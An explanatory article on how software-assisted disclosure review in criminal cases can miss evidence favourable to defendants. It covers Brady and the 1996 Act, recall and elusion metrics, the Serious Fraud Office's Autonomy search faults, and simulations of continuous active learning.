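# AI review of large evidence sets and the risk of missing evidence that helps the defendant

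## Disclosure review and the measures of what it finds

In disclosure review, investigators and prosecutors search the material they hold for items that the defence has a right to see. In the United States this is part of the process called discovery. The most important items are exculpatory, meaning that they help the defendant by pointing away from guilt or by weakening a prosecution witness. *Big Data and Brady Disclosures*, Chen's 2024 note in the New York University Law Review, gives the example of cell phone location data that contradicts an eyewitness who put the defendant at a drug stash house. A victim's text message may also show that he never got a close look at the man he later identified. The police usually come across such evidence first, so the defence depends on the prosecution to find it and hand it over.

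Disclosure review used to mean reading through a file. Large cases now involve millions of documents, and software selects which ones a person reads. If the software ranks an exculpatory document too low, reviewers may never read it, and the defendant may never learn that it existed.

### The duty to disclose

The American disclosure rule comes from *Brady v. Maryland*. Maryland courts had convicted Brady and his companion, Boblit, in separate trials of a murder committed during a robbery, and sentenced both to death. Brady admitted taking part but testified that Boblit did the killing, and his lawyer asked the jury only to spare his life. Before the trial, the lawyer had asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but withheld one, dated July 9, 1958, in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady learned of it only after an appeal court had upheld his conviction. Justice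 Douglas (1963) wrote for the Supreme Court that withholding favourable evidence after a request violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution". The court upheld a Maryland decision that gave Brady a new trial on his punishment but not on his guilt.

Later courts both widened and limited the rule. According to Chen, a defendant who wants a retrial must now show that the evidence favoured the defence, that the prosecution suppressed it, and that the suppression caused prejudice. Evidence that discredits a prosecution witness counts as favourable, and an accidental failure to disclose counts as suppression. But some federal appeals courts confine the duty to evidence that helps the defence on its face, such as another suspect's confession. In those courts, prosecutors need not disclose a document that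 helps only when combined with other facts. Courts also disagree about how hard prosecutors must look for favourable evidence.

England and Wales put the duty in a statute, the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996*. Parliament passed it in response to repeated disclosure failures that had contributed to several well-documented miscarriages of justice (Home Office, *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime*, 2026). Under section 3, the prosecutor must disclose any prosecution material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the case against the accused or of assisting the accused's own case, or else state in writing that there is none. Nobody has to show that the material would have changed the verdict. The duty covers unused material, which is relevant material that the prosecution holds but does not rely on at trial. The police list it on schedules, which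 the prosecutor uses to decide what to inspect. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (Fisher, 2025), an independent review for the government, found some officers unsure whether the test is objective or a matter of their own opinion. The government has since agreed to state in official guidelines that it is objective.

### The size of the search

When Parliament passed the 1996 Act, the papers in a case often fitted into a single box. An average fraud case now contains over four million documents, according to the Home Office's July 2026 announcement *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, which gives no source for the number. One person reading a document a minute would need about 67,000 hours, or some forty working years. The largest case at the Serious Fraud Office, which handles major fraud and bribery, has 48 million documents. Fisher thought it "inconceivable" that officers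 could review that much accurately by hand. The government has accepted this, and the Home Office plans to amend the code of practice under the Act to make clear that nobody has to review every item manually.

Prosecutors could instead give the defence everything, but the defence would then have to do the searching. Chen writes that American prosecutors often do this, knowing that defence lawyers will cope no better with terabytes of data than they did. Fisher considered the same idea for England and Wales, where it is called "giving the keys to the warehouse", and rejected it. He concluded that it would require a change in the country's philosophy of justice, new data protection law and much more public money.

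### The stages of a review

A large review goes through eight stages, though teams merge some of them and go back to others:

1. Collection: investigators gather devices, accounts and business records and copy their contents.
2. Processing: software extracts the text of each file and builds an index from it.
3. Keyword filtering: the team applies search terms and date ranges and sets aside whatever does not match.
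4. Ranking or classification: a model scores the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant, or sorts them into relevant and not relevant.
5. Human reading: reviewers open the documents that the model put forward and label them.
6. Stopping: the team decides that further reading would turn up too little to be worth the effort.
7. Validation: the team estimates, usually from random samples, how much the review found and how much it missed.
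8. Disclosure: the prosecutor applies the legal test to what the reviewers found and gives the defence the material that meets it.

A document lost at one stage stays lost at the next unless somebody looks for it. Most of the losses that software causes happen when it selects documents for reading, and teams have three main ways of making that selection.

Keyword search returns the documents that contain chosen words or combinations of words. It is quick and easy to explain, but it misses documents that discuss the matter in words the searcher did not think of. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched the documents of a train accident case until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. The Crown Prosecution Service's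 *Disclosure Manual* nevertheless says that keyword searching "has been validated for use across the criminal justice system". It cites a Court of Appeal judgment and the Attorney General's guidelines for this, so "validated" there means that the law permits such searches, not that anyone has measured how much they find.

In technology-assisted review (TAR), reviewers label some documents as relevant or not relevant, and a model learns which words and other features go with each label, then ranks or classifies the rest, according to EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019). In one widely used form, continuous active learning (CAL), the model retrains after each batch of labels and gives reviewers the documents it now ranks highest. British law enforcement agencies already use AI tools that turn a large data set into a prioritised list of files, according to Mondaq's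 *The Future of Disclosure*, a law-firm briefing on the Fisher review.

In language-model review, a person writes instructions that say what counts as relevant, and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, labels each document according to them. The model doesn't need a set of labelled examples to learn from, although teams usually test and revise the instructions on a sample. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's comment on a US ruling, treats the language model as another tool in the old TAR workflow of scoping, classifying and validating. That is right as far as measurement goes, because the same measures apply whichever tool picked the documents.

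### Recall, precision, prevalence and elusion

Suppose a fraud case has 4,000,000 documents, of which 200,000 are relevant, and 40 of the relevant ones are exculpatory. The software selects 400,000 documents for review. The team reads them all and correctly identifies the 160,000 relevant ones, including 10 of the 40 exculpatory ones. It never opens the other 3,600,000, which are called the unreviewed set, or the null set in American usage. The total comes from the Home Office's average, and the other numbers are invented to keep the sums easy.

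| | Read | Not read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 160,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| of these, exculpatory | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Not relevant | 240,000 | 3,560,000 | 3,800,000 |
| All documents | 400,000 | 3,600,000 | 4,000,000 |

Prevalence, which e-discovery firms often call "richness", is the share of documents in a set that are of the kind being sought. Of the 4,000,000 documents here, 200,000 are relevant, a prevalence of 5%, and 40 are exculpatory, a prevalence of one in 100,000.

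Recall is the share of the documents sought that the review found, here 160,000 out of 200,000, or 80%. That figure is not unusual. EDRM/Duke Law use a goal of at least 80% in a worked example, but they warn readers not to treat the example as a standard of what is reasonable.

Precision is the share of the selected documents that are of the kind sought. Here it is 160,000 out of 400,000, or 40%, so the team spent most of its reading time on irrelevant documents. Selecting more documents tends to raise recall and lower precision. People also confuse the two measures. In the 1985 experiment, precision was 79%. Most of the documents the lawyers opened were relevant, which may be why they believed they had found most of the relevant ones.

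The elusion rate is the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. In the example, 40,000 of the 3,600,000 unreviewed documents are relevant, a rate of about 1.1%.

Although the elusion rate is only 1.1%, one relevant document in five is missing. A low elusion rate becomes more misleading as relevant documents become rarer. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives the example of a collection in which 1% of the items are relevant. An audit showing that missed relevant items make up no more than 0.5% of the whole collection guarantees only that recall is at least 50%. In the fraud case, the elusion rate for exculpatory documents is 30 in 3,600,000, or one in 120,000, but the review has missed three quarters of the exculpatory documents.

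Recall for the exculpatory documents is therefore 10 out of 40, or 25%. Nobody could work that out from the overall recall of 80%, because the 40 exculpatory documents are only 0.02% of the relevant ones, too few to affect it noticeably. Overall recall would still be exactly 80% if the team had found all 40 and 30 fewer of the other relevant documents, or none of the 40 and ten more of the others. A prosecutor who truthfully reports 80% recall has therefore said almost nothing about the documents the law is most concerned with. The example doesn't prove that real reviews do worse on exculpatory material than on the rest. That depends on the tool and on what people trained it to look for, and measuring it requires counting the exculpatory documents separately.

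The example also assumes that the readers make no mistakes. In one study that Grossman and Cormack cite, human reviewers found on average 59% of the relevant documents, with individual results from 25% to 80%. Losses at successive stages compound, so if keyword filtering, TAR and human reading each catch 70% of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole review catches 34%. In the fraud case, readers who recognised only 70% of the relevant documents they read would find 112,000 instead of 160,000, and recall would drop from 80% to 56%. The elusion rate would not change, because it is measured by sampling the unread documents. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, points out that such a sample cannot include documents that reviewers have already misread.

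Someone has to decide which documents are relevant, and competent people disagree about this far more than outsiders expect. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) re-analysed a review of 45,004 documents from an archive of the opioid industry. The first-pass reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that a subject-matter expert judged relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers had accepted. A recall figure therefore always depends on someone's judgments of relevance, and two figures are comparable only if they rest on the same judgments. Grossman and Cormack call a recall of 70%, or any other score, "meaningless in isolation".

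The disclosure test probably leaves even more room for disagreement than ordinary relevance does. Whether a document could assist the defence depends on what the defence is, and the prosecution may not know that when the review begins. Partly for this reason, English prosecutors have to keep disclosure under review as the case develops. In the example, the number of exculpatory documents might rise from 40 to 60 by trial.

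### Why nobody notices a missed document

When software flags a useless document, a reader opens it, sees that it is useless and moves on. In the fraud case this happens 240,000 times, which is expensive. But when software sets aside a document that would have helped the defendant, no one reads it, so the mistake goes unnoticed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call such a miss irrecoverable because people cannot review or label the document later, and no model trained on the selected documents can learn from it.

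They also prove that a team cannot get around this by studying the documents it did select, however carefully it labels them. In the example, the team would read the same 400,000 documents and get the same results whether the unread pile held 30 exculpatory documents or none, so it cannot tell from those results which is true. It has to sample the unread pile. American courts sometimes order this in civil litigation, as one did in January 2023 in a dispute between the companies O2COOL and Deal Genius, according to a special master's decision on FindLaw. But if 30 of the 3.6 million unread documents were exculpatory, a random sample of 2,000 would include at least one of them less than 2% of the time.

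The defendant is in no better position to object. Brady's lawyer knew enough to ask for Boblit's statements, and the prosecution already had the missing confession. In a case with four million documents, the defence cannot ask for an email it does not know exists, and the prosecutor who failed to disclose it may not know either. The English schedules of unused material help only partly, because the police list what appears relevant to them, and a document that no one has opened may be covered only by a general description of a large body of material, or not listed at all. Official statistics do not fill the gap either. Fisher looked for data on whether the problems practitioners described to him were real and how large they were, and found that the system had none.

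## Getting every document into the search

In the fraud example, all four million documents were in the index, so anyone who typed the right words could have found any of them. A real index may be incomplete, because software can lose documents when it unpacks the files on a seized laptop, extracts their text, removes duplicates or builds the index of words. Recall and elusion rates don't measure these losses, because both are calculated only from documents the software loaded. For example, a random sample of the unreviewed set can't include an email that never reached the index.

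### How documents drop out during loading

Processing software first discards files that no reviewer needs, such as parts of the operating system. It then opens container files, which hold other files, like a zip archive or the single file in which Microsoft Outlook can store a whole mailbox. If a container is corrupt, needs a password or is too big for the software, everything inside it is left out of the index. Reviewers who search afterwards get no warning, because the search results don't show that documents are missing from the index.

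The software then extracts the text. An email already contains text, but a scanned letter is a picture, so optical character recognition (OCR) software has to identify the characters by their shapes. According to *An inspection of the handling and management of disclosure* (2024), a report on the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) by the prosecution inspectorate, HMCPSI, OCR can misread characters and so corrupt the index on any e-discovery platform. If it turns "Morris" into "Monis", a search for Morris will miss the page, even if the name is legible. Encoding errors can cause similar problems in documents that were never on paper. Computers store characters as numbers and use one of several tables to convert them back. Software that uses the wrong table can replace an accented letter or a pound sign with odd symbols, and a search will no longer match the word containing it.

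Reviewers call an email and its attachments a family. If the software indexes each file in a family separately and the team reviews only the files that match a search, the team may miss evidence that helps the defendant. For example, a search for a supplier's name may bring up an attached invoice but not the covering email, in which the defendant, a manager, wrote that he thought the invoice was fake and refused to approve it.

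Removing duplicates can remove evidence. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each file and keeps one file for each code. If the team sets it to compare emails only by sender, date and subject, two emails that match on those details but have different attachments get the same code, and the software drops one of them. Even an exact duplicate can matter because of where it was found. For example, one copy of an audit report might be in a shared folder and another attached to an email that an accountant sent to a director. If the software keeps only the folder copy, the report remains but nothing connects it with the director.

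Several of these problems arose in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the public inquiry into how the Post Office used figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system, to prosecute hundreds of people who ran its branches. In July 2023 the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, postponed the evidence of Gareth Jenkins, a former engineer at Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, because the Post Office had produced relevant documents so late. The Post Office attributed its disclosure failures to how it had removed duplicates, chosen search terms and handled attachments. One document, a guide for investigators that sorted suspects by offensive racial labels, had come to light in May 2023 through a member of the public's freedom of information request.

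### The full stop in the G4S case

In 2013 the SFO began to investigate whether G4S, a security company, had overcharged the government for electronically tagging offenders. G4S agreed in 2020 to pay a £38.5 million penalty under a deal that spared it a trial, and the SFO charged three former employees, Richard Morris, Mark Preston and James Jardine, with fraud. All three pleaded not guilty. The SFO kept the several million documents in the case on a system called Autonomy Introspect, and wrote search terms to find material for disclosure. It listed the terms in its Disclosure Management Document (DMD), which English prosecutors use to explain to the court and the defence how they are approaching disclosure.

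Anyone could read the terms, but few people knew how Autonomy applied them. In a 2025 reply to a freedom of information request, the Serious Fraud Office explained that its version of the software gave special treatment to six characters: the full stop, the colon, the forward slash and the signs @, % and £. Where one of them touched a word, the software in effect made it part of the word. A search for "bribe" therefore missed the word at the end of a sentence, because the index held it with the full stop attached. Users could get round this with wildcards, which are symbols that stand for other characters, but the two wildcards behaved differently:

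| Text in the document | Search for "bribe" | Search for "bribe?" | Search for "bribe*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bribe | found | missed | found |
| bribe. | missed | found | found |
| bribe: | missed | missed | found |
| bribes | missed | found | found |
| bribery | missed | missed | found |

A user who replaced "bribe" with "bribe?" would have recovered the word before a full stop and lost the plain word.

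Autonomy returned a document if the word appeared even once without one of the six characters beside it, so it found most long documents. If one mention in five had such a character beside it, independently of the other mentions, a document that used the word once would have a 20% chance of being missed. The chance would fall to 4% with two mentions and to less than 1% with three. Short documents were therefore the most likely to be missed, and people often say things plainly in short emails. Names were a particular problem. Hickman & Rose (2024), the law firm that defended Morris, gave the example of a search for a person's name that missed the name inside an email address. Even the asterisk may not have fixed that, since by the SFO's description it matched only characters that came after it, and in many addresses the surname follows a full stop.

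The SFO's internal guidance described the punctuation rule, but HMCPSI found that some of the people on the case who needed to know the rule were unaware of it, and that the others had not realised its possible effect. Nobody ran any of the search terms with a full stop or colon until the middle of 2022.

That summer the SFO wrote to Morris's lawyers that it had originally missed a key document supporting his defence "because of the punctuation". The SFO did not explain in the letter what this meant, according to Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, the Hickman & Rose partner who represented him. The SFO had by then invited the defence to propose its own search terms. But those searches ran on the same index and failed in the same way, as the journalist Maria Shahid reported in the Law Gazette in 2026. Lawyers on both sides had looked at the search terms without spotting the fault.

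In September 2022 the judge found "flaws" in the original search terms and ordered the SFO to run most of them again. The SFO had already postponed the trial once, from January 2022 to January 2023, and had hired an outside company to help with the review. In December 2022 the SFO admitted that it would not be ready for the second date either. On 10 March 2023 it offered no evidence, and the defendants were acquitted. It had concluded that disclosure would take many more months, by which time the defendants would have spent over ten years under investigation or prosecution.

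Besides punctuation, HMCPSI blamed late planning, staff changes, weak oversight and poor record-keeping. It found that the SFO had undertaken to review everything on its internal case drive and in the team's shared mailbox, which held documents the SFO had written or received while working on the case. But it listed the drive and the mailbox as one item each and marked both as not disclosable, although it later gave the defence a considerable amount of material from them. No software fault was involved, and HMCPSI thought the team had probably run out of time.

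### Sixty-six past convictions

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) knew by October 2022 that G4S was not the only case affected. In another 2025 reply, it said that it had told the defendants in both cases about the problem during their prosecutions, and that one case had gone to trial and ended in a conviction. It later began to review all 66 past cases that had used Autonomy and produced a conviction. In February 2025 Matthew Wagstaff, the SFO's interim director of legal services, announced in *Initial findings of our e-discovery review* that it had completed a first pass through every case. The SFO had given priority to people still in prison.

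The review has three stages and consists mostly of reading old paperwork. At the first stage, a reviewer looks for records of how the team built its search terms. The review of that case will probably end there if the records mention the punctuation rule or that the team followed the written guidance, or if the search terms contain suitable wildcards. At the second stage, the reviewer looks at other records and talks to staff who are still at the SFO. A case goes to a senior lawyer at the third stage only if it remains unclear or the team evidently did not know the rule. The lawyer considers whether there is a real prospect that more work would find something affecting the safety of the conviction. If so, the SFO may rerun searches, usually only a selection of them.

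The SFO has consistently said that it has found nothing that casts doubt on any conviction. This claim is narrow because the disclosure test in the 1996 Act no longer applies once a court has convicted someone. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Nunn*, the duty then covers only material that might cast doubt on the safety of the conviction. The SFO told defendants that it need not hand over a document that meets the pre-trial test but fails this one, and that it would resolve doubts in the defendant's favour.

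By mid-2025 the SFO had rerun searches in four of the 66 cases, all of which had led to prison sentences. The corrected searches produced 23,648 more items. The SFO reviewed these using what it called "tailored approaches" and found nothing that might cast doubt on a conviction. At that point it had disclosed no further documents to any defence team.

The difference between the two tests arose in practice in March 2026. *SFO Backs Conviction After Finding Undisclosed Material* (Crosby, 2026) reported that the SFO had acknowledged finding material it should have given to a defendant before trial, but maintained that the conviction was still sound. *UK fraud agency defends cases after evidence doubts linked to software* (Coyle, 2026) reported that the SFO was responding to reports that a convicted person might use evidence from the review in an appeal.

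Houssemayne du Boulay objects that nobody outside the SFO can tell in how many of the 66 cases it reran the searches. He told Shahid that it has resisted doing so in the reviews he knows about. The SFO answered that it had corrected the search terms wherever it needed to repeat a search, but did not say how often that was. Hickman & Rose's *Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay interviewed about SFO disclosure problems at GIR Live* (2026) records his call for an independent review and for a count of the documents missed in each case. The SFO makes these decisions itself, with input from the Attorney General's Office, HMCPSI and an oversight group that it describes as independent. It says that the law does not allow it to hand such decisions to outsiders, and that a defendant who disagrees can go to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice.

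Houssemayne du Boulay acts for defendants, but he is right on the main point. Records can show that a team followed the guidance, but in the G4S case people misunderstood guidance that had been there all along. Running the corrected search shows directly what the old one missed. The work also looks manageable. The four cases produced about 5,900 extra items each, or roughly 100 hours of reading at a minute an item. If the other 62 were similar, the whole exercise would take one person between three and four years. The true figure could differ considerably, as the SFO did not choose the four at random and some of the others were clearly unaffected. In its defence, the SFO cites the Supreme Court's view that current investigations should come before closed ones when resources are short, and it points out that its teams often used overlapping search terms, which made a complete miss less likely.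 It adds that searches always leave some risk of missing relevant material and that the courts accept this, although the courts accepted that risk for searches that work as their users believe.

### Axcelerate and the unopened containers

In 2018 the SFO bought OpenText's Axcelerate to replace Autonomy, and it spent several years moving its cases across. HMCPSI welcomed the change, partly because Axcelerate treated punctuation differently. But in February 2025 Wagstaff disclosed that SFO staff had found an "encoding issue" affecting how some words appeared in documents loaded into Axcelerate, and that fixing it had taken some months. He said the SFO had informed all relevant defendants whose cases were in court.

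The number of cases affected by the encoding fault is not public. In 2024 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) refused to release it, and said it kept no central count of the defendants it had told because each case team wrote to its own defendants. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, accepted that publishing the number of cases might help suspects work out whether the SFO was investigating them. But he ordered the SFO to release the number of Autonomy cases under review, and found that it held the information needed to count the defendants.

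In late November 2025, with the Autonomy review nearly finished, the SFO found another fault in the old system. It affected the London Mining case, in which the company's former chief executive, former finance chief and consultant were accused of conspiring to bribe an official in Sierra Leone. More than 40 container files had failed to process. Houssemayne du Boulay, who represented the consultant, Ariel Armon, says they then sat untouched for years. The containers held about 600,000 files, many of them new to the case. The anti-corruption group Spotlight on Corruption reports in *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* (2026) that the SFO needed to review 19,000 of these files for disclosure.

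On 12 February 2026, ten years after the investigation began, the SFO offered no evidence against all three defendants. It told the Law Gazette it had concluded that there was no longer a realistic prospect of conviction, after weighing long delays to the trial, difficulties in obtaining and reviewing material, and problems with witness evidence. The containers had badly disrupted the timetable, but according to the SFO the case had other weaknesses too.

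The review of the 66 convictions could not have found the containers, because it examined how teams had built their search terms, and even a perfect search term finds nothing in a file that is not in the index. HMCPSI had not found them either. In April 2024 its inspectors described a "robust system with sufficient checks" for handling seized material and thought the risk of losing any was extremely low. They were assessing whether the SFO keeps what it seizes, and it had kept the container files, but the people searching could not reach them.

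On the day the case ended, Emma Luxton (2026), the SFO's director of operations, announced in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* that the container fault might have affected about 20 cases but did not affect Axcelerate. By then the SFO had resolved one of those cases and had three of the original 66 left to review. The Serious Fraud Office's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), published in July, reported that the SFO had reviewed seven container cases, again with no sign that it had missed anything affecting the safety of a conviction. The stated aim had also changed. In February, Luxton wrote that the SFO needed to satisfy itself that it had missed no "relevant and disclosable material". By July, the aim was to establish that it had missed nothing that could have affected the safety of the convictions. Under the July wording, unlike the February one, the SFO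 could meet its aim even if it had missed a document that the defence should have had before trial, provided the document would not now upset the verdict.

Houssemayne du Boulay argues that the software was not the real problem, because people could have warned the defence about the punctuation and reprocessed the containers. HMCPSI took much the same view of the punctuation fault, finding that Autonomy worked as designed but its users did not understand the design. Houssemayne du Boulay also wants the SFO to obtain the forensic accreditation that dozens of police forces and other agencies already hold.

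### Search terms that miss the point

Even when every file is loaded and every word is indexed correctly, a search finds only documents that contain the words someone chose. HMCPSI noted a widespread belief that search terms return everything relevant, which it attributed to people's experience of searching in Word and Outlook.

David Blair and M. E. Maron ran the 1985 train accident experiment described earlier, in which the lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found only about 20%. The collection held about 40,000 documents. Paralegals ran the searches, and the lawyers read the results and asked for changes until they were satisfied. To estimate what was missing, Blair and Maron sampled the documents that the searches had not returned and gave the samples to the lawyers to judge, without telling them where the documents came from.

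Much of the shortfall came from vocabulary. The searchers had looked for "accident", the word used by people who wrote critically about the event. Those who were involved in it, and perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The experiment is forty years old and covered a single case on a single system, so the 20% is a poor guide to how a particular search would do today. The observation about vocabulary holds up better, and it is a problem for prosecutors because they draw up search terms from the allegation. In a bribery case the terms will include "bribe" and "kickback", while an email that gives an innocent reason for the payment may mention only an agent's commission.

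### Checking that nothing is missing

The simplest check is to count the files. Every file on a seized device should end up in the index, on the list of discarded system files, on the list of removed duplicates or on the list of failures. If a million files went in and these add up to 980,000, the team has to look for the other 20,000. The team has to count the files inside containers, preferably with a different tool from the one that loaded them. In the London Mining case, a count that treated each container as one file would have put the gap at 40-odd files, but each of those held about 15,000 others on average. Comparing sizes also helps, because if a 20-gigabyte mailbox produced no emails, something has plainly gone wrong. The team needs to repeat the count whenever data moves to a new system. Counting would not have caught the punctuation fault in the G4S case, where the documents were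 all present and only the matching was wrong. It also doesn't reveal that the team set the duplicate filter too broadly, because the lost emails appear on the list of duplicates and the total is still right. To find that mistake, someone has to open a sample of the removed files and compare them with the copies that the software kept.

Processing software can also produce an exception report, a list of the files it could not open or read. Somebody then has to find the passwords, try other programs and record what remains unreadable, so that the prosecutor can tell the defence about it. If Houssemayne du Boulay's account of the containers is right, this follow-up failed. An exception report also omits failures that the software did not recognise. For example, the software may count a scanned page as a success even if it extracted no text or only gibberish. Sorting documents by the amount of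 text per page and opening those with almost none will catch many of these failures, but will miss a page on which OCR misread only the name.

To test the search itself, a team needs documents whose contents it already knows. It can make a dozen small files that contain the same unusual word in different places, such as mid-sentence, before a full stop, before a colon, inside an email address, in an attachment, in a zip archive attached to an email, and in a scan. It then loads the files, searches for the word and checks which ones come back. An hour of such testing in 2009, when the SFO adopted Autonomy, would have exposed the punctuation rule. However, the test covers only the conditions somebody thought to include, and few people would have thought to include a pound sign.

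A random version of the test avoids this problem. Someone draws 300 files at random from a list of everything on the original devices, including the contents of containers, opens each one in its ordinary program, picks a distinctive word and searches for it. If the searches find all 300 files, the team can be 95% confident that searches of this kind fail for no more than about 1% of the files. In a case of four million documents, that still allows for 40,000 failures, so the test is much better at finding large faults than small ones. The London Mining fault was large. Shahid gives six million documents as the average for an SFO case in 2017. If London Mining was about that size, one file in ten was missing, and a random sample of 30 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one missing file. The sample must come from the devices, because a sample from the index would have contained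 none of the missing files.

To check the documents that were indexed but matched no search term, the team reads a random sample of them. In the fraud example, 2,000 documents from the unreviewed set would include about 22 relevant ones, enough to show which words the searchers had not thought of. The team should also check why the search missed each of the 22. If a document plainly contains a search term, the fault lies in the index or in how the software matches words. A sample like this could have revealed the punctuation rule years earlier. Sampling will seldom find the exculpatory documents themselves, because they are too rare, and it can't include documents that were never loaded.

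## Training a ranking tool to find evidence that helps the defendant

Whether anyone reads an indexed document depends on where the software ranks it, and the software learns to rank from examples. If prosecutors train it only on evidence of guilt, it may find nearly all of that evidence but rank a record of the defendant's alibi near the bottom.

### How continuous active learning works

Continuous active learning (CAL) repeats a short cycle:

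1. The team picks a first batch of documents, at random or with a keyword search.
2. Reviewers read the batch and label each document positive (wanted) or negative.
3. The software fits a classifier, a formula that separates the positive documents from the negative ones as well as it can.
4. The software scores every unread document with the classifier and ranks them all.
5. Reviewers read and label the documents at the top of the ranking.
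6. The software fits the classifier again with the new labels, and the cycle continues until several batches in a row contain nothing positive.

The simplest classifier is linear. The software gives each word a weight, and a document's score is the sum

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where x₁ measures how prominent the first word is in the document, w₁ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. Words that occur mostly in positive documents get positive weights, and words that occur mostly in negative documents get negative ones. A score of zero marks the boundary between the two classes, and reviewers next see the documents that lie furthest on the positive side.

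A CAL team reads the highest-scoring documents first, because it wants to read every positive document and as few others as possible. Other forms of active learning give people the borderline documents to label, because the model learns most from those, which makes sense if the aim is a good classifier. CAL's approach works well for ordinary relevance. Cormack and Grossman's 2014 paper, *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols*, compared training methods on eight review tasks, four of them from real legal matters. Active learning that began with a simple keyword search required significantly less reading to reach any given recall than training on examples chosen without the software.

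The US Department of Justice has such a tool, RelativityOne, as Hartline, Shan and colleagues note in *AI Suppression* (2026). The department's manual tells prosecutors they should generally review all the evidence they gather, but its chapter on discovery does not mention technology-assisted review (TAR).

### Why the ranking drifts away from exculpatory documents

Suppose the defendant in the fraud case is a finance manager accused of approving fake invoices. The incriminating emails name one supplier, pass between the same five people over three months and refer to the payments as "the parcel". Once reviewers have labelled a few of these emails, the tool gives those names and words high weights and ranks the other incriminating emails at the top.

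The manager's defence is that someone else used his login. At the time of one approval he was at a parents' evening, and the only record is an email to the school confirming a 7 p.m. appointment. Nothing in that email has a positive weight. The word "school" may even have a negative weight, since reviewers will have rejected dozens of emails about school runs and sick children. Another email would weaken the main prosecution witness's evidence, because it shows that she blamed the manager for a missed promotion. It shares no distinctive words with the invoices or the parents' evening email, so finding either exculpatory email doesn't help the software find the other.

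Hartline and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. Evidence of an alibi, coercion, another person's guilt or a witness's bias may come from different people and years, and may share no words with the incriminating evidence or with other exculpatory evidence. They infer this from the nature of such evidence and have not measured it in real cases. *New Metrics to Encourage Innovation and Diversity in Information Retrieval Approaches* (2023), a study of search in general, offers some support. Researchers read a sample of relevant documents on six test topics. The documents that most search systems found were directly about the topic, while those that few systems found had a different focus but still contained relevant passages.

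Some exculpatory documents are unlikely to be missed. If the manager had emailed a colleague that he thought an invoice was fake, the email would contain the supplier's name, the word "invoice" and the right dates, so a tool trained on incriminating emails would rank it highly. The tool is most likely to miss documents that have nothing to do with the alleged crime except that they help the defendant.

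A second difficulty is that a reviewer who opens the email about the parents' evening has no reason to label it positive without knowing that the manager denies using his login that evening. Prosecutors can therefore miss such evidence in good faith. Hartline and colleagues cite a study by the law professor Jennifer Mason McAward of 386 American court rulings on *Brady* claims between 2004 and 2022, in which 42% of the violations that came to light were unintentional.

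### The simulations

To find out what CAL does with evidence of this kind, Hartline and colleagues, who are three computer scientists and a law professor, ran it on invented data. Each document is a point on a flat surface, and points that are close together stand for documents with similar content. There are four data sets of 1,600 points, 500 of them incriminating. The points form clusters around chosen centres, and the basic classifier is a straight line. The simulations cover four risks:

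- Asymmetric labelling: reviewers label incriminating documents as positive but not exculpatory ones.
- Asymmetric rate: exculpatory documents are so much rarer than incriminating ones that the first batch contains few or none.
- Incompatible classification: the software can separate either kind from the irrelevant documents, but no single classifier captures both.
- Asymmetric classification: the exculpatory documents are so varied that even a search for them alone works badly.

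In the table, "one run" means a single search for both kinds of evidence, and "two runs" means a separate search for each. Reviewers label both kinds as positive, except in S1.

| | Exculpatory documents | Search | What happened to the exculpatory documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 100, easy to separate | One run, only incriminating documents labelled positive | Never found |
| S2 | 100, easy to separate | One run | Found, but more slowly than the incriminating ones; little irrelevant reading |
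| S3 | 10, easy to separate | One run | Never found |
| S4 | 10, easy to separate | Two runs | Found soon after random selection hit the first one |
| S5 | 100, with irrelevant documents in the way | One run | Mostly missing when the incriminating ones were complete; the rest cost much irrelevant reading |
| S6 | As in S5 | One run, multicalibration | Found before the incriminating ones, with much irrelevant reading |
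| S7 | As in S5 | Two runs | Found before the incriminating ones were complete |
| S8 | 100, in three scattered groups | Two runs | Not all found without much irrelevant reading |
| S9 | As in S8 | One run, multicalibration | Found, but with a lull partway and more irrelevant reading |
| S10 | As in S5 | One run, support vector machine | Much as in S2 |
| S11 | As in S8 | One run, support vector machine | Much as in S2 |

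The data in S1 were very easy to separate, since one straight line divides everything the team should find from everything else. But the reviewers labelled exculpatory documents as negative, so each one they reviewed became an example of what to rank low, and the search ended when the incriminating documents ran out. In S2 the only change was that the reviewers labelled both incriminating and exculpatory documents as positive, and the search found both.

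S3 failed even though the reviewers labelled everything correctly and a suitable straight line existed. With ten exculpatory documents among 1,600, a random first batch may well contain none. The software then draws its line between the incriminating documents and the irrelevant ones, and the exculpatory documents end up on the wrong side. They can stay there for the rest of the review, because nobody reads one and gives it the label that would correct the line.

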